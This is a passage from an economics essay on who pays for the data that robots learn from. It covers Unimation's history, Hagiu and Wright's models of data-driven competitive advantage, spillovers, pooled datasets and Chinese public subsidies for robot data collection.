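Few investors were willing to wait that long. Inventors Digest reports that Joseph Engelberger, who ran Unimation, told the History Channel he visited 46 companies before one believed the robot was possible. The money came from two industrial companies. Condec financed the invention, and the railway-car maker Pullman invested $3 million in 1962. Pullman's new managers lost interest in the mid-1970s, about when the robots became profitable, and Condec bought Pullman's 51% share.

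Munson says Unimation owed Condec $19 million by 1981. Unimation sold shares to the public that year, which paid off the debt and left only $6 million to run the business. Westinghouse bought the company for $107 million in December 1982. Unimation did badly under Westinghouse, which sold it to the Swiss company Stäubli in 1988.

### When data protect the leader

Investors who cover early losses hope that the data will keep rivals away later. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that use customer data to improve their products. Learning in this model raises what customers will pay, rather than lowering the cost of production as it did for T. P. Wright's aeroplanes. Each firm is willing to subsidise today's customers by up to the amount that winning them adds to its future profits.

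If the two products are otherwise equal, the winner is the firm with the larger value of

$$W = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t} f(N+t)$$

Here $f$ is the value that learning adds to the product, $N$ is the number of periods in which the firm has already had customers, and $\delta$ is what a dollar next period is worth today. $W$ is a weighted average of the product's present and future value, with more weight on the near future.

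Suppose the leader's robot is worth $10,000 a year to a customer. A newcomer's robot is worth nothing in its first year, while it learns, and $12,000 a year after that. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, $W$ is $10,000 for the leader and $10,800 for the newcomer, so the newcomer can afford to win customers with subsidies. If its robot needs two years to learn, its $W$ falls to $9,720 and the leader keeps the customers. The leader also keeps them if the newcomer's robot needs only one year but both firms value next year's dollar at 80 cents. A newcomer that starts with less data can therefore still win customers, but it needs a robot that learns better and investors who are willing to wait.

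The model assumes that both firms know their learning curves in advance, so neither subsidises customers by mistake. Robot developers do not know theirs in advance, and some will fund years of losses on robots whose learning curves level off too early.

How long a company's lead lasts depends largely on how soon extra data stop helping. Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of smart thermostats, which learn a household's preferences quickly. Nest was first to sell one but now faces strong competition. Data protect a leader better where rare cases matter, as in driving, because most of the commercial value may come from the last few points of accuracy.

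Robots could fall at either end of this range, depending on the job. At a slope of 0.5, a rival would need 49 hours of seed data, or about $6,000 of teleoperation, to enter the parcel job where a failure costs $1. It would need 16,000 hours, or about $2 million, to enter the job where a failure costs $20. A lead is therefore worth least in the easy jobs that make good starting points, and a developer probably won't recover its losses there by raising prices.

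It also matters whether one customer's data help another. When a robot learns to grip soft bags, every depot benefits, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. Learning where one family keeps the plates is within-user learning. It makes that family reluctant to change supplier but doesn't help the developer win other customers. In their model, the winning firm earns more from across-user learning than from within-user learning, other things being equal. The lack of much evidence that deployment data transfer from one job to another is therefore a concern for investors in home robots.

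Hagiu and Wright cite some field evidence from web search. A 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues found that a search engine's results improve as it collects more data on earlier searches, and that information about the individual user is especially valuable. Search engines therefore seem to benefit from both kinds of learning, but each extra search may still add little. In the experiments on Google's telephone directory, doubling the language model's data raised recognition by only about 3 points.

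A company can also lose its lead because rivals find other data. Speech-recognition software once had to learn each user's voice, which favoured companies with loyal users. Once developers could pre-train on existing databases, many companies could offer good speech recognition. Pre-trained robot models could have the same effect. If a rival's robot can learn a task from five minutes of recordings, a leader's thousands of hours on that task no longer give it much advantage, except perhaps in handling rare failures.

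### What rivals learn without paying

Data that don't protect the leader from rivals may still be valuable to others. Suppose teaching robots to load dishwashers would cost a developer $10 million and earn it $6 million, while rivals who copied its methods or hired its engineers would earn another $9 million. The project would be worth $15 million in total, but the developer would lose $4 million, so it doesn't start. Economists call the rivals' gain a spillover. Arrow's theory implies that firms which ignore such gains invest too little, and that a subsidy (of at least $4 million here) could make everyone better off.

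Unimation used patents to recover part of the value that other companies gained from its work. Munson says ASEA, Cincinnati Milacron and IBM paid royalties on the robots they sold, and Kawasaki had built more than 2,400 Unimates under licence by 1983. But the licensees were also taking Unimation's customers and making its technology obsolete.

When a company deploys learning robots, rivals can easily see which jobs the robots do well and which grippers work, so the company gets only part of the benefit of finding out. Recordings are easy to keep secret, so a company may be willing to pay for them, but every rival then has to pay for much the same recordings again. Gasgoo describes such duplication as widespread in China.

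Governments could force a market leader to share its data, but Hagiu and Wright show that this can hurt customers. A newcomer that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to sell at a loss to collect its own. The leader then faces less competition and can charge more until the sharing happens. In their model, customers lose overall when the newcomer's product falls just short of winning without the data. They gain when it is further behind, and the total benefit to firms and customers together never falls.

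That analysis assumes the leader has already learned everything it can, so it leaves out a drawback that matters more for robots. Today's developers are still deciding how much data to collect, and they would probably collect less if they had to give it away.

Voluntary sharing avoids this problem, though its scale has been small. In 2023, according to Davison, 21 institutions combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot into a collection called Open X-Embodiment. It took only a few months to assemble and held about 2,000 hours of recordings, compared with a few tens of hours in the largest sets then used in research. Pertsch, one of the organisers, says a robot whose own data included no Coke cans could pick one up after training on other robots' recordings. Most robot foundation models now use at least part of the collection.

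Universities could pool their recordings because they do not compete for customers, and it was cheap because the recordings already existed. But the pooled data came to 2,000 hours, 0.4% of what Generalist collected for itself, and most of it came from laboratories. A supplier that serves different industries may be a better way to pool commercial data, because the companies it serves do not compete with each other. Physical Intelligence, for example, trains on data from Weave, which folds laundry, and Ultra, which packs orders.

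### Who pays now

Investors cover most of the early losses of robot start-ups. Engelberger complained in Electronic Design's *Joseph Engelberger* (2008) that the dot-com years had taught investors to expect quick returns from small sums, whereas robotics needs much more money for much longer. Money is easier to find now, as Figure's $3.5 billion commitment to computing shows, but it is unclear whether investors will wait 19 years.

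Customers can pay part of the cost by buying a robot before it is reliable, but most are reluctant to take that risk. Engelberger's later company rented out HelpMate, a robot that carried medicines and supplies around hospitals, so a hospital could "fire" one that didn't work out. Engelberger thought it unreasonable to ask anybody to put up $20,000 for a new product and hope. After the company changed hands in 1997, the new owners decided to sell the robots instead and, by Engelberger's account, sales fell. 1X now offers its NEO home robot to buy or rent. Renting leaves more of the risk with the developer, which then needs more money from investors.

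Very large users have the strongest commercial reason to pay. If a better robot costs $1 million to develop and saves $50,000 a year at each depot, a company with one depot would recover the money in 20 years, and a company with 100 depots would recover it in about ten weeks. Amazon develops robots for its own warehouses, so it keeps benefits that would spill over to rivals if the warehouses belonged to different companies. It also doesn't have to persuade a customer to share recordings. Tesla could do the same with Optimus in its car factories. These companies have little reason to share what their robots learn, which is a disadvantage for everybody else.

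Governments are the other main source of money, and China's are especially active. According to Li Hui, deputy head of Shanghai's Pudong district, quoted by 董, Pudong has more than 130 robotics companies. The district offers a million square metres of start-up space for at most one yuan per square metre a day, and gives promising start-ups a million yuan (about $140,000) a year for three years. At the teleoperation prices used earlier, one start-up's three-year grant would buy about 3,300 hours of recordings, nearly as many as the 3,553 hours that Allshire and colleagues released.

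Public money also goes into companies that sell data. Maniformer, which AgiBot spun off early in 2026, raised several hundred million yuan from private and state-owned investors in its first four months. It is working with a government research institute and the national data standards committee to speed up the development of common standards for robot data.

According to Li, AgiBot had built 15,000 robots by the end of June, and its annual revenue grew from 300,000 yuan in 2023 to a billion in 2025. These figures don't show what the subsidies contributed or how many of the robots do useful work.

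Some centres collect data directly. Xinhua's *Data drives embodied intelligence at robots' training base in Beijing* (2026) describes a base where more than 120 models of robot train in over 30 settings, including homes, shops and factories. The centre that runs it has also released a dataset called RoboMIND, and its more than 6 million downloads suggest that other developers are interested in the data. But Xinhua doesn't give the base's cost, and downloads don't show whether anyone's robot improved, so it is hard to judge whether the money was well spent.

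Yao Maoqing, the head of Maniformer, estimates that general-purpose robots need about 100 million hours of data to succeed at 70% to 80% of common tasks out of the box. Collecting that data would cost $500 million with recordings of people, at $5 an hour, or $12.6 billion with teleoperation. Yao sells data and so has a financial interest in the estimate. A robot with one narrow job needs far less data.

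Governments have also decided against paying. In 1975 a report for the French government gave little encouragement to a national programme on industrial robots. The report predicted steady prices and no major technical improvements before 1978, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1975*. Unimation was then making only 15 to 20 robots a month. Japanese conglomerates started making robots in the late 1970s and soon became serious competitors. France might have gained from starting earlier, but Unimation's history shows that an early start does not guarantee lasting success.

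### Objections to paying for data

Critics of publicly funded data collection most often say that nobody will use the results. Liu Lige, who runs warehouse robots at the Chinese retailer JD's logistics company, told a conference that laboratory recordings show parcels of standard shapes, while real warehouses are full of reflective packaging, soft bags and tangled tape. Wu Wei of Manifold AI added that the industry concentrates on recording and neglects cleaning, labelling and checking the data, Gasgoo reports. A government that pays by the hour makes this worse, because it rewards recording whatever is easiest.

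A robot programme could pay for results, as USPS did with its handwriting software. For example, it could pay for a reduction in failures on a fixed set of difficult objects and keep the test secret from the people collecting the data. This is harder for general-purpose data, whose value may appear years later in a robot that nobody has built yet.

Public money can also tie an industry to an inferior design. If a centre buys one maker's arms and records thousands of hours on them, developers have a reason to keep using that design even after a better one appears. Unimation made a similar mistake without any subsidy. Engelberger insisted that powerful robots had to be hydraulic, but General Motors wanted electric ones and formed a partnership with the Japanese company Fanuc instead. The Beijing base reduces this risk by training many models of robot, but this leaves it with less data for each.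 Recordings of people are safer in this respect because they are not tied to any robot design.

Customers may refuse to share their data because a recording of an assembly line can reveal how fast it runs and what the next product looks like. A developer can offer a discount in return for the data. In the parcel example, if an hour of deployment data were worth only a tenth as much as an hour of teleoperation, it would be worth $12.60, slightly more than the robot's hourly running cost. The developer could then, in principle, let a customer use the robot for free in exchange for the recordings. But nobody has measured the data's value well enough to make that offer safely, and a carmaker might reject it anyway to protect a design worth far more.

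Workers who are recorded may be teaching a machine to do their jobs, and they can't easily say no when their boss asks them to wear a camera. A small bonus may be fair pay for being filmed, but not for losing the job. Any new jobs may not go to the workers who lost theirs. Munson quotes a 1983 study that concluded industrial robots eliminated mainly unskilled and semi-skilled jobs and created ones that required a technical background.

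Resistance was weaker where robots took over work that people disliked. Munson says European unions welcomed robots for dangerous jobs, and the first Unimate handled red-hot metal. Workers will probably agree to be recorded more readily if developers start with such jobs, but head cameras are most useful for ordinary work that many people would like to keep.
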